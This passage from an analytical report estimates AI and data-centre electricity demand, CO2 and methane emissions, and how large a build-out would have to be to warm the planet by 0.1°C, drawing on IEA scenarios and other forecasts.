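| Base | Shipments follow industry forecasts | 945 | 1,193 | 1,193 |
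| High Efficiency | Demand as in Base, with better software and hardware | 868 | 1,013 | about 970 |
| Headwinds | AI spreads slowly and investment falls | 833 | 942 | about 700 |

The IEA's lowest forecast for data-centre electricity use rose by a third in a year. In 2025 the IEA thought that weak demand for AI might leave use flat from about 2030, at around 700 TWh. It now expects data centres to use nearly twice as much as today even if the AI industry disappoints, because companies have already invested so much.

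The highest case, the Lift-Off Case, changed most in the near term. In the 2025 version, data centres' electricity use would have tripled between 2024 and 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. The 2026 report lowers the 2030 figure to 1,008 TWh because shortages of memory chips and slow grid connections are holding back construction. Its text still gives the old range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, but its data tables give 942 to 1,637 TWh.

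Emissions in the Lift-Off Case would be about 480 MtCO2 in 2035, assuming the carbon intensity implied by the IEA's central forecast. That is a little over 1% of the CO2 the world now emits from fossil fuels.

Demand could exceed the Lift-Off Case. All four cases come from the same model, and the IEA itself says demand could be higher after 2030. Other forecasters disagree widely with the IEA and with one another. The IEA reviewed hundreds of estimates and found large differences even for past years.

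### How much of it is AI?

The IEA's total covers everything data centres do, including the email, web hosting, online banking and streaming they already handled before anyone used a chatbot.

It expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than three times as much as in 2025. They therefore used about 150 TWh in 2025, or three-tenths of all data-centre electricity. Their use grew by 50% that year, which implies an increase of about 50 TWh, out of about 70 TWh for all data centres. By 2030 they would use about half of all data-centre electricity.

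A report prepared for the IEA, which Gabbatiss cites, estimates that AI accounted for 5 to 15% of data-centre power in recent years and could reach 35 to 50% by 2030. Taking 10% of the 2025 total gives 49 TWh, a third of the figure for AI-focused data centres. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since AI's share is rising fast, but some is due to different definitions.

AI-focused data centres do some ordinary computing, and ordinary data centres run some AI. The systems that choose which posts and adverts people see also learn from data, and an estimate that includes them will be much higher than one limited to chatbots. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, a review for general readers, attribute the wide spread of estimates to these differences in definition and to companies publishing little about what their servers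 do. Neither figure counts AI that runs on phones, cars and robots.

Some estimates cover only the training of models, which misses most of the electricity AI uses. Researchers at Facebook reported in 2022 that running finished models took about 70% of the power they used for machine learning, training 20% and experiments 10%. The IEA thinks the balance across the industry has now shifted decisively towards running models.

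### From AI's electricity to AI's emissions

Estimates that agree on AI's electricity use can still differ on its CO2 emissions, because some grids emit more per unit of electricity than others. Rottenberg and colleagues compare two older language models of almost the same size. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, emitted about 500 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while training BLOOM, an open model, emitted about 25 tonnes. Training GPT-3 used three times as much electricity, from a grid that emitted more than seven times as much per unit.

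For AI as a whole, the simplest carbon intensity to use is the average for all data centres, about 0.43 MtCO2 per TWh. The right one for estimating the emissions that AI causes is the marginal figure, which counts only the extra power generated to meet AI's demand. It would be nearly 0.7 if gas and coal plants supplied that power in equal parts.

Most estimates, including the IEA's, also leave out emissions from making chips and servers and constructing the buildings that house them. These emissions are hard to quantify. A 2021 review that Rottenberg and colleagues cite estimated that manufacturing, mining and transport produce 30% of all information technology emissions, and use produces the other 70%. If the same split held for AI, its full carbon footprint would be 43% higher than that of its electricity alone.

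A 30% share for manufacturing is probably too high for AI on today's grids, because the 2021 figure includes phones and laptops, which people switch off or leave idle for much of the day. Suppose an H100 chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the building's power, and runs at 70% of that. On the world's average grid, its electricity use would emit nearly 4 tonnes of CO2 a year, or 19 tonnes over five years. Making the chip and everything around it would have to emit about 8 tonnes to reach 30% of the total, which seems like a lot.

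If wind farms supplied the same chip instead, its electricity would cause about half a tonne of emissions over five years, and manufacturing would very likely account for more. Manufacturing emissions also come at the start of a machine's life, so they make up a larger share of the total during a boom than they would in an industry that was only replacing old equipment. Much of the rise in Microsoft's emissions since 2020 came from building data centres, including the steel, concrete and chips, rather than from powering them.

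Each of these choices multiplies the others. Here is what they do to a rough estimate for 2025:

| What the estimate includes | TWh | MtCO2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as 10% of data-centre electricity, at the average carbon intensity | 49 | 21 |
| All AI-focused data centres, at the average carbon intensity | 150 | 65 |
| All AI-focused data centres, if gas and coal plants supply the power equally | 150 | 101 |
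| The same, plus manufacturing and construction at 30% of the total | 150 | 145 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of seven, though the arithmetic in every row is correct. The middle figures of 65 to 100 Mt, or about 0.2 to 0.3% of the world's fossil emissions, seem the most reasonable. Even the last row is less than 0.4%.

### Cheaper tasks and heavier tasks

The energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Google reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 60-watt incandescent bulb for about 14 seconds.

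Better chips explain only a small part of this. The IEA finds that leading AI chips do 30 to 40% more work per watt each year. Better software matters more, since the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold cut each year. If both trends apply to running models, together they cut energy about fourfold a year. The rest has to come from measures such as answering many people's requests at once, reusing earlier results, doing the arithmetic with fewer digits, and handing easy questions to smaller models.

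Some of those gains, such as those from putting idle chips to work, can happen only once. A tenfold gain every year also can't continue for long, because after a decade it would amount to a ten-billion-fold gain per task.

Meanwhile, people are giving AI work that takes much more computing. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents plan and carry out jobs in many stages, using other software as they go. Based on tests of openly available models, the IEA estimates that the chips use about 0.05 Wh for a short text answer from a medium-sized model and about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much, for an agent that reasons through a moderately complex job. Generating a video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text answer.

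This is why the electricity used by a single chatbot question is a poor guide to AI's effect on the climate. Suppose people asked AI 10 billion questions a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, and each used 1 Wh, which is a high estimate. The total would be 3.7 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. If people instead gave AI agents 10 billion jobs a day at 50 Wh each, the total would be over 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

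AI agents can work unattended and start other agents, so human attention doesn't obviously limit the number of jobs they run, as it limits the number of questions people can type. The IEA points out that ordinary text questions can't account for the tens of gigawatts that individual AI companies are trying to secure. It also notes that none of the companies that publish energy figures per question has said how it will divide its future capacity among different kinds of work.

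Demand for AI has so far grown faster than its energy efficiency. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, so if their energy per task fell tenfold, they did about 15 times as much work. Over the same year, the main AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue. Much of the extra work must have come from heavier use by each person, or from training.

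Efficiency has made little difference to total electricity use because a server at full load draws about the same power whether it answers one question a second or a hundred. Better software therefore saves electricity only if companies buy fewer servers or leave some idle, and at present they are buying as many as they can get. Even the IEA's High Efficiency Case lowers consumption in 2035 by only 15%.

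That could change if people ran out of new uses for cheaper AI. In the early 2010s, more efficient equipment offset most of the growth in computing, and data-centre electricity use hardly rose. In the 2025 version of its Headwinds Case, the IEA projected the same pattern after 2030.

### Does a small share settle the matter?

Many people who work on energy think the alarm about AI is out of proportion, and they have a strong case based on current emissions. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data-centre emissions at about 180 MtCO2 in 2024, excluding backup generators. That was 0.5% of the 35 Gt the world emitted by burning fuel, and AI caused only a fraction of the data-centre emissions. Aviation emits about 2.5%. Cement and steel each emit roughly 2.5 Gt, about 14 times as much as data centres, and cars and vans emit around 3.5 Gt.

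Data centres also account for only a small share of the forecast growth in electricity demand. In the IEA forecast that Gabbatiss charts, they add 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030, which is 8% of the total increase. Air conditioning adds 651 TWh, electric vehicles 838 TWh and industry 1,936 TWh. Headlines about data-centre demand doubling or tripling are accurate, but the starting point is low. Halving the emissions from steel would save about seven times as much CO2 as switching off every data centre in the world.

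Critics reply that any emitter looks small if you divide the world finely enough. Britain emits less than 1% of the world's CO2, and so do most other countries. The steel industry is a large emitter, but each steelworks accounts for only a small share of the total. A tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whoever emits it, so a small share doesn't excuse a company that powers its chips with coal when it could have used a cleaner source.

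This is a good argument against exempting data centres from climate policy, but it doesn't support the claim that AI could be decisive. If AI causes 0.2% of emissions, it has about as much influence on whether an ice sheet tips as any other source of 0.2%.

The IEA names data centres, road transport and aviation as the few sectors whose emissions are still rising, and in its Lift-Off Case data centre emissions grow the most. Evans reports that, in the IEA's latest outlook, global CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025. If other sectors cut their emissions and data centres don't, data centres' share of the total will grow even if their own emissions stay flat. If global fossil emissions fell to half of today's level, 350 Mt from data centres would be nearly 2% of the total.

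Data centres would slow yearly progress in cutting emissions noticeably but modestly. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an IEA forecast that data centres will emit about 320 Mt in 2030, so their emissions would rise by some 23 Mt a year. That rise would cancel about a sixth of the fall in fossil emissions that the Global Carbon Project expects for 2026.

Data centres strain the grid much more in some countries than in others. The IEA expects them to cause roughly half the growth in electricity demand in the United States and Japan by 2030. Data centres already use about 21% of Ireland's electricity and 79% of Dublin's. Where grids are this crowded, a new data centre may compete with heat pumps and car chargers for connections. If people keep burning gas and petrol as a result, no estimate of AI's emissions includes that CO2. The IEA warns that this could happen, though the effect is probably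 small for the world as a whole.

AI could have a decisive effect on the climate only if its electricity use keeps growing rapidly. Data-centre electricity use doubles every four and a half years at 17% annual growth, while that of AI-focused data centres doubles every 20 months at 50%. If the 50% growth continued for ten years on the same mix of power, AI-focused data centres would use about 8,700 TWh in 2035 and emit about 3.7 GtCO2 a year. That would equal 10% of today's fossil emissions, up from 0.2% now, so AI's small share today is poor evidence that its share will stay small.

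In the IEA's Base Case, growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres slows immediately to about 25% a year. If it continued at 50% a year, these data centres alone would use about 1,140 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects for all data centres even in its Lift-Off Case.

Recent evidence is mixed. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months, which is faster than 50% a year, and it expects the largest technology companies to raise their investment by 75% in 2026. But total data-centre demand grew in 2025 by about as much as the IEA had forecast, and chips and grid connections are in short supply.

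High growth rates are also easier to reach from a low base. In 2025, AI-focused data centres increased their electricity use by 50%, or about 50 TWh. If they kept growing by 50% a year through 2035, they would add about 2,900 TWh in that year alone, nearly three times as much as the whole world now adds in a year.

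## How large a build-out would warm the planet by a tenth of a degree?

To warm the planet by 0.1°C, a build-out would have to draw about 2.5 TW from gas-fired power stations continuously for 25 years. That is roughly 70% of the world's current electricity generation. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), from the energy think tank Ember, reports that renewables generated 10,730 TWh in 2025, or 33.8% of the world's electricity. Total generation was therefore about 31,750 TWh, an average of 3.6 TW.

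A tenth of a degree is less than four years of warming at the present pace. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human activity warmed the planet by 0.27°C per decade between 2016 and 2025. But an extra 0.1°C would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of crossing a tipping threshold that could lie anywhere in a 3°C range.

### From one gigawatt to a tenth of a degree

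The calculation is a chain of multiplications:

warming = average power × 8,760 hours × carbon intensity × years × warming per tonne

An efficient gas plant without carbon capture emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Supplying 1 GW continuously, it emits 3.5 million tonnes a year, or 88 million tonnes over 25 years. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, those emissions warm the planet by about 0.00004°C. Reaching 0.1°C would take about 2,540 GW of these plants, each running for 25 years.

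The formula uses average power draw, not the capacity that companies announce. Data centres drew an average of 48% of their capacity in 2025. At that rate, a build-out that drew 2.5 TW would need 5.3 TW of capacity, and at 70% it would need 3.6 TW.

Doubling the years of operation has the same effect as doubling the power, so we can measure the total in terawatt-years. With gas-fired electricity, 0.1°C of warming takes about 63 terawatt-years, which could be 2.5 TW for 25 years, 1.6 TW for 40 years or 6.3 TW for ten years.

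The table applies the formula to several build-outs, each running on gas for 25 years.

| Build-out | Average power | TWh a year | GtCO2 over 25 years | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres in 2025 | 55 GW | 485 | 4.9 | 0.002°C |
| All data centres in 2030, IEA forecast | 108 GW | 950 | 9.5 | 0.004°C |
| All data centres in 2035, IEA Lift-Off Case (2025 version) | 194 GW | 1,700 | 17 | 0.008°C |
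| One terawatt | 1,000 GW | 8,760 | 88 | 0.04°C |
| Enough for a tenth of a degree | 2,540 GW | 22,200 | 222 | 0.1°C |

Data centres' current power mix emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, so assuming they run entirely on gas for 25 years is close to assuming that their power never gets cleaner. Even then, their electricity use would have to be 23 times the IEA's forecast for 2030 to cause 0.1°C of warming. If the world kept warming at its present pace, 25 years of emissions at the forecast level would make it reach any given temperature about two months sooner. Running one terawatt of data centres on gas for the same period would make it do so about a year and a half sooner.

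The gas generators that developers are installing at data centres seem likely to add far less than a tenth of a degree. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power may supply data centres by 2030. If all of it ran at full capacity for 25 years and emitted 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, as simple turbines do, it would add about 0.001°C.

AI-focused data centres would draw about one terawatt in 2035 if their electricity use kept growing by 50% a year. If they then ran on gas for another 25 years without growing further, they would cause a little over 0.04°C of warming.

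Real build-outs grow over time. If the power draw rose steadily from zero over 25 years, it would have to reach about 5 TW to cause 0.1°C of warming, because the average would be half the final level. If data centres' electricity use instead grew by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, and all that electricity came from gas, they would take about 33 years to use the 63 terawatt-years. By then they would be drawing 10 TW, nearly three times what the world's power stations now produce.

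### How much the fuel changes the answer

The size of the build-out needed depends heavily on where its electricity comes from. The figures below are the average power it would have to draw for 25 years.

| Power supply | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | 0.01°C | 0.1°C | 0.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.95 | 0.11 TW | 1.1 TW | 5.3 TW |
| World average grid, 2025 | 0.435 | 0.23 TW | 2.3 TW | 11.7 TW |
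| Gas | 0.4 | 0.25 TW | 2.5 TW | 12.7 TW |
| World average grid, 2030 forecast | 0.36 | 0.28 TW | 2.8 TW | 14.1 TW |
| Near-clean power | 0.05 | 2.0 TW | 20 TW | 101 TW |

The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives both figures for the world's grid. Near-clean power here means either large solar farms, counting the emissions from making the panels, or a supply that is carbon-free seven-eighths of the time and runs on gas for the rest.

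A build-out could plausibly cause 0.01°C of warming. If data centres used as much electricity every year as the IEA expects them to use in 2030, and it all came from coal, they would cause that much warming in 25 years. Causing 0.5°C in the same time would take about 44 GtCO2 a year, slightly more than people now emit from fossil fuels and deforestation combined. On near-clean power, even 0.1°C would take more than five times the world's present electricity generation.

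Location matters for the same reason. On India's grid, which emitted 0.695 tonnes per MWh in 2025, 1.5 TW would be enough to warm the planet by 0.1°C. On the European Union's grid, at 0.17 tonnes per MWh, it would take 6 TW.

The average-grid rows work well for small build-outs but are misleading for large ones. A build-out that draws 2.3 TW would use nearly two-thirds as much electricity as the whole world generates today, so its carbon intensity would depend mostly on the new power stations built to supply it. The grid's average carbon intensity is also falling, and the IEA forecasts a decline of 3.7% a year until 2030. If that rate continued for 25 years, the intensity would average about 0.28 kg of CO2 per kWh, and warming the planet by 0.1°C would take 3.7 TW, slightly more than the world's power stations now produce.

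Supplying 2.5 TW from gas would also take more gas than the world now burns. That demand would raise the price of gas and lead other users to burn less of it, so some of the build-out's emissions would replace emissions that would have happened anyway. If those users switched to coal, though, the total could be even higher. The formula ignores these effects and treats every tonne as additional.

### How much more or less warming a tonne might cause

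The IPCC's likely range is 0.27 to 0.63°C of warming per 1,000 GtCO2. At those rates, running 1 TW on gas for 25 years would warm the planet by 0.024 to 0.055°C, so warming it by 0.1°C over the same period would take 1.8 to 4.2 TW. There is a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside the IPCC's range. If that chance splits evenly between the two sides, there is about a one-in-six chance that less than 1.8 TW would be enough.

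Forster and colleagues use the same central estimate of 0.45°C, five years after the IPCC's assessment. In their carbon budgets, the CO2 that the world can emit rises by only 184 Gt for each extra 0.1°C of warming, instead of 222 Gt, because the budgets leave room for warming from other causes, such as methane and the loss of air pollution that reflects sunlight. A data centre's CO2 doesn't cause that other warming, so 222 Gt is the right figure to use here.

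This uncertainty does not affect AI's share of the warming. If each tonne warms the planet more than scientists expect, emissions from AI, cars and steelworks all cause more warming in the same proportion. But it would then take fewer total emissions to cross a threshold.

### What leaking methane adds

Natural gas is mostly methane, so even a small leak between the well and the power station can matter a lot.

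Burning a kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kg of CO2, so a plant that emits 400 kg of CO2 per MWh burns about 145 kg of methane. If 2% of the gas leaks before reaching the plant, about 3 kg escapes for each MWh. Over 20 years, a kilogram of methane from fossil fuels warms the planet about 82 times as much as a kilogram of CO2, according to the IPCC. The leak is equivalent to another 245 kg of CO2 per MWh, which raises the plant's effect on the climate by 61%.

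| Share of gas that leaks | Extra warming over about 25 years | Power needed for 0.1°C |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.5 TW |
| 1% | 30% | 2.0 TW |
| 2% | 61% | 1.6 TW |
| 3% | 93% | 1.3 TW |

Leak rates vary widely between gas fields, and companies often measure them poorly. In 2018, Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the US oil and gas industry leaked methane equal to 2.3% of the gas it produced, about 60% more than the government's estimate. Some of that methane comes from oil wells, so attributing all of it to gas slightly overstates gas's leak rate. With a leak rate of around 2%, running 1 TW on gas for 25 years would cause 0.06°C of warming instead of 0.04°C. Coal mines leak methane too, so the figures for coal are somewhat too low.

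Many official comparisons average methane's effect over 100 years, which cuts it to about 30 times that of CO2. By that measure, a 2% leak adds only 22%. The 20-year figure is a better guide to the temperature after 25 years of operation, because most of the methane then in the air would have leaked recently. The 100-year figure better reflects the lasting damage, because if the data centres shut down after 25 years, most of the methane warming would fade within a few decades while the CO2 warming would remain.

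Leaks therefore matter most if the concern is a temperature peak around mid-century. They reduce the climate advantage of gas over coal, but even with a 3% leak rate, a build-out would need more than 1 TW to cause 0.1°C of warming.

### Could a smaller build-out keep emissions from falling?

A build-out far too small to warm the planet by 0.1°C can still keep the world's emissions from falling. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by only 0.4% in 2026, or about 150 MtCO2. Data centres used about 70 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and on the world's average grid that extra electricity emitted about 30 MtCO2. If they add the same amount in 2026, they will cancel a sixth of a fall that would otherwise have been about 0.5%.

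The true figure could be much higher. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) cites an Energy Institute estimate that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, up 130 TWh from the year before. That total is 62% higher than the IEA's, and the growth is nearly twice as large. Generating an extra 130 TWh would emit about 57 Mt on the average grid, or nearly 90 Mt if gas and coal plants supplied it in equal parts.

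It is hard to tell whether the extra electricity came from fossil fuels. Fulghum and colleagues found that clean generation grew by 887 TWh in 2025 while demand grew by 849 TWh, so fossil generation fell by 38 TWh. The new data centres may still have relied on fossil fuels, because most of the new wind and solar farms would have generated the same electricity anyway. Without the growth in data centres, fossil generation could have fallen by about 108 TWh instead of 38.

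The reply is that some of those wind and solar farms exist only because technology companies agreed in advance to buy their power. Where that is true, the new farms supply the data centres' added demand, so their growth added little CO2. The 30 Mt estimate falls between these two views and is reasonable as a rough figure.

To cancel a fall of 150 Mt, data centres would have to add about 44 GW of average power draw in a single year if they ran on gas, 40 GW on the average grid or 18 GW on coal. The IEA estimates that they added 8 GW in 2025, and the Energy Institute estimates 15 GW. On the average grid, they would therefore have to grow about five times as fast as the IEA's estimate, or nearly three times as fast as the Energy Institute's. That is a large increase, but it is much closer to current growth than 2.5 TW is.

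Cancelling the fall every year would be harder, because the power draw would have to rise by another 44 GW each time. After 25 years, data centres would be drawing 1.1 TW from gas. By then they would have emitted about 50 GtCO2 in total, enough to warm the planet by 0.02°C, a fifth of 0.1°C.

The comparison is so sensitive because the world's emissions are hardly changing, which means almost any growing source can seem to decide whether they rise or fall. According to Fulghum and colleagues, the global power sector's emissions fell by only 6 Mt in 2025, which makes the data centres' 30 Mt look large. But the sector's emissions had risen by 237 Mt the year before, partly because of hot weather. The Global Carbon Project expects India's fossil emissions to rise by 4.4% this year, which would add roughly 140 Mt, nearly five times as much as the data centres.

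If the world were cutting its emissions quickly, the same growth in data centres would make little difference. Bringing fossil emissions from 38.2 Gt to zero by 2050 would take cuts of about 1.6 Gt a year, and the 30 Mt from data-centre growth is 2% of that. Data centres can delay a peak in emissions this much mainly because everyone else is cutting so slowly.

The IEA forecasts that emissions from electricity will stay roughly flat until 2030, even though demand grows by 3.6% a year. If so, growth in data centres could keep power-sector emissions from falling. But the fall it prevented would be small, because data-centre emissions would grow by only about 23 Mt a year, which is 0.16% of what the world's power stations emit.

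### Would it make the planet warm noticeably faster?

The speed of warming may matter as well as the final temperature, as van Westen and colleagues found for the AMOC. One terawatt running on gas emits 3.5 GtCO2 a year, which warms the planet by about 0.016°C per decade, or 6% of the present rate of 0.27°C.

Forster and colleagues estimate the present rate of warming at 0.2 to 0.4°C per decade, so the terawatt's share could be 4 to 8%. That range is about 13 times as wide as the warming the terawatt would add per decade. Scientists could calculate the terawatt's contribution from its emissions, but they couldn't detect it in the temperature record.

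CO2 emissions, now 43.3 Gt a year, cause about 0.19°C of warming per decade. Most of the rest of the present warming comes from other greenhouse gases and from cleaner air, so the terawatt would add 8% to the world's CO2 emissions but only 6% to the pace of warming.

Warming does not become dangerous at any particular increase in pace, so any cut-off is a judgement. A 10% increase, to about 0.3°C per decade, seems a fair minimum for an effect that climate policy would have to take into account. The table gives the average power needed to reach that pace and to double the current one.

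| Effect on the climate | Coal | World average grid, 2025 | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming speeds up by a tenth | 0.7 TW | 1.6 TW | 1.7 TW |
| Warming speeds up to twice the present pace | 7.2 TW | 15.7 TW | 17.1 TW |

If data centres ran on gas power, they would have to use nearly half as much electricity as the world generates to speed up warming by a tenth, and almost five times the world's generation to double its pace. In the IEA's central forecast, data centres emit about 350 MtCO2 in 2035, which would add 0.6% to the present pace.

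Leaked methane affects the pace of warming more than the 25-year total, because much of its warming comes in the first years after it escapes. With a 2% leak, 1 TW of new gas power would warm the planet by about 0.028°C in its first decade, which is a tenth of the present pace. The CO2 alone would add 0.016°C. A fast build-out could therefore reach a tenth of the present pace with 1 TW, instead of the 1.7 TW needed without leaks, but only for the first decade or two. After that, methane would break down nearly as fast as it leaked, and only the CO2 would keep adding to the warming at the same rate.

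All these percentages are relative to a world that still emits more than 40 GtCO2 a year. If everyone else cut their emissions to a quarter of today's level, 1 TW of AI running on gas would emit about a quarter of the remaining total. If everyone else reached net zero, warming would otherwise roughly stop, but the terawatt would add 0.016°C per decade for as long as it ran.

Stopping that rise without shutting down the data centres would mean removing 3.5 GtCO2 from the air every year. New removal technologies, not counting tree planting, now remove about 2 Mt a year at most, so they would have to grow about 1,600-fold.

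## Could AI's power use reach terawatts?

Data centres drew 55 GW on average in 2025. Their power use would have to grow about 45-fold to reach 2.5 TW, which would warm the planet by a tenth of a degree if gas supplied all of it for 25 years. Most long-range projections put their power use at a few hundred gigawatts in 2050. The highest projection, based on technology companies' own claims, implies up to 1.4 TW as early as 2040.

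Going much beyond that would probably require AI to do a large part of the world's research, manufacturing and construction. Such an economy could also build clean power far faster than people do now.

### What today's growth rates imply

At a steady growth rate, the time needed to reach a target is:

years = ln(target ÷ present level) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| What grows | Level in 2025 | Growth a year | Reaches 1 TW | Reaches 2.5 TW |
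|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres, at their 2025 rate | 55 GW | 17% | 2044 | 2049 |
| AI-focused data centres, at the IEA's rate to 2030 | 17 GW | 25% | 2043 | 2047 |
| AI-focused data centres, at their 2025 rate | 17 GW | 50% | 2035 | 2037 |

Only AI-focused data centres are growing at the 50% rate. The others used about 6% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If all data centres grew at the 50% rate, they would reach 2.5 TW within about nine years. If each group kept its own rate, the total would be growing by about a third a year in 2030, because AI's share would keep rising. So the 17% rate can last only if AI's growth slows.

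Growth at the 50% rate would become implausible within a decade or so. In the last year before AI-focused data centres reached 2.5 TW, they would add about 7,300 TWh of electricity demand, nearly nine times as much as the whole world added in 2025. Even at 17%, they would add 3,200 TWh in the final year.

Researchers have overestimated data centres' electricity use before. In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, and almost 8,000 TWh in their worst case. The IEA now expects 950 TWh that year, even after an AI boom that few people predicted. Computing grew enormously, but efficiency improved much faster than Andrae and Edler assumed.

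Chip sales point to faster growth than the IEA expects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Data Insights* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Computing power per watt rises roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the power needed to run each quarter's new chips is growing about 1.8-fold a year. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If capacity grew at that rate, it would reach about 96 GW at the end of 2027 and 1 TW around the end of 2031.

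The first part of that path is physically possible. The IEA cites analysts who think memory-chip production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. With cooling, that would bring total capacity to about 90 GW. But staying on the path would then require adding about 75 GW in 2028 and 240 GW in 2030, while the IEA expects companies to add around 20 GW of AI servers in 2030. Much of the disagreement about AI's future power use is about whether chip production can grow tenfold in a few years.

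### How far the long-range projections go

Few researchers have tried to forecast data-centre demand beyond 2035. The most careful attempt is *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). The pathways are five storylines that climate scientists use to describe how population, income and politics might develop this century.

Fan and colleagues started with the IEA's figures for 2030. They then compared changes in data-centre electricity use with changes in a United Nations index of how digital countries are, which covers telecoms networks, education and online public services. Between 2010 and 2017, when efficiency gains offset the growth in computing, a 1% rise in the index went with a 0.5% fall in data-centre electricity use. In the early 2020s, it went with a 7.5% rise. They used the earlier period to set a lower limit for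 growth up to 2050 and the later period to set an upper limit.

Across the five pathways, data centres use 1,800 to 5,000 TWh in 2050, an average draw of 0.2 to 0.6 TW. The middle pathway gives 2,500 TWh, with a range of 770 to 4,300 TWh. In North America and Europe, uncertainty about efficiency and demand within the industry is larger than uncertainty about how society develops.

On the middle pathway, data-centre demand grows by 4.9% a year after 2030. At that rate it would pass 1 TW in about 2076 and 2.5 TW in about 2096. On the highest pathway, demand reaches 5,000 TWh in 2050. If it rose steadily to that level from 950 TWh in 2030 and gas supplied all of it, the emissions would cause only about 0.01°C of warming.

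The method probably understates how much power advanced AI could use. The UN index cannot rise above 1, so projected growth in demand slows as countries approach the top of the scale. That makes sense if demand comes from people, who can spend only so many hours online, but less sense for AI agents that work unsupervised. Fan and colleagues also set their central estimate close to the IEA's forecast for 2035, so any error in that forecast carries through to their estimate for 2050.

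Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy combined projections from leading consultancies and reached much higher figures. They found that the technology industry's energy demand could rise 5- to 25-fold by 2040. If data centres' electricity use grew by the same factors from its 2025 level, they would draw an average of 0.3 to 1.4 TW in 2040. The upper figure would require 24% annual growth for 15 years.

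The researchers acknowledge that the projections depend on claims by technology companies, which have an interest in persuading investors and governments that demand will be huge. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The centre estimates that data centres produce nearly 1.5% of global emissions, which is close to their share of electricity use but about three times the IEA's estimate of their share of emissions. It expects data-centre emissions to grow by 15 to 30% a year and reach 8% of the world's total in 2040. But growth of 15% a year would multiply them eight-fold by then, to about 12% of today's total, and 30% would multiply them 51-fold.

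Fan and colleagues report that in Surge, a scenario from the oil company Shell, AI and the wider computing infrastructure use about 5,000 TWh in 2050. They also compared other forecasts and treated one of almost 8,000 TWh a year, or 0.9 TW on average, as an extreme outlier. That figure matches Andrae and Edler's worst case.

### What companies want and what they are building

AI companies talk about far more power than these researchers project. In a September 2025 blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. In January 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time.

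A factory producing one gigawatt a week would produce 52 GW a year. Servers last about five years, so it could keep about 260 GW running, about a tenth of 2.5 TW. Five companies with 500 GW each would reach 2.5 TW, so the largest companies' combined ambitions do reach terawatts. But these are hopes with no date, budget or list of sites.

Projects that already have sites are much smaller. OpenAI's Stargate programme should pass 9 GW by 2029, but Epoch AI found only 0.3 GW running in April 2026. The largest AI data centre now operating is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that it can supply about 1 GW to its computing equipment. The largest under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW in 2028. Drawing 2.5 TW would take about 1,300 sites of that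 size, assuming that each ran at 70% of capacity and used a fifth more power for cooling.

The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW by mid-2028. If the largest is instead Fairwater, at 2.3 GW, the pace will have slowed to a doubling every 16 months. But developers can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, so they still have time to start a larger site.

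Across the industry, the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted more than 23 GW under construction in September 2025, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Data Centers Are Projected to Consume 3% of Global Electricity*. More recently, the IEA identified 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, according to Morales (2026), *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. At 70% of capacity, they would draw 35 GW, or 1.4% of 2.5 TW.

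Requests for grid connections suggest much higher demand. By January 2026, large users in Texas, most of them data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW, up from 63 GW about a year earlier. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and the IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share of these projects will go ahead.

Market forecasters expect data centres' power demand to grow steadily. The consultancy Gartner puts peak demand at 104 GW in 2025 and 132 GW in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. JLL, a property firm, expects capacity to rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). US AI capacity could grow faster, from about 5 GW to over 50 GW by 2030, according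 to a forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute covered in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. All of these are peak figures.

### Chips, turbines and grid connections

A build-out of this size would strain several supply chains that are already struggling.

| What is scarce | Present limit or delay |
|---|---|
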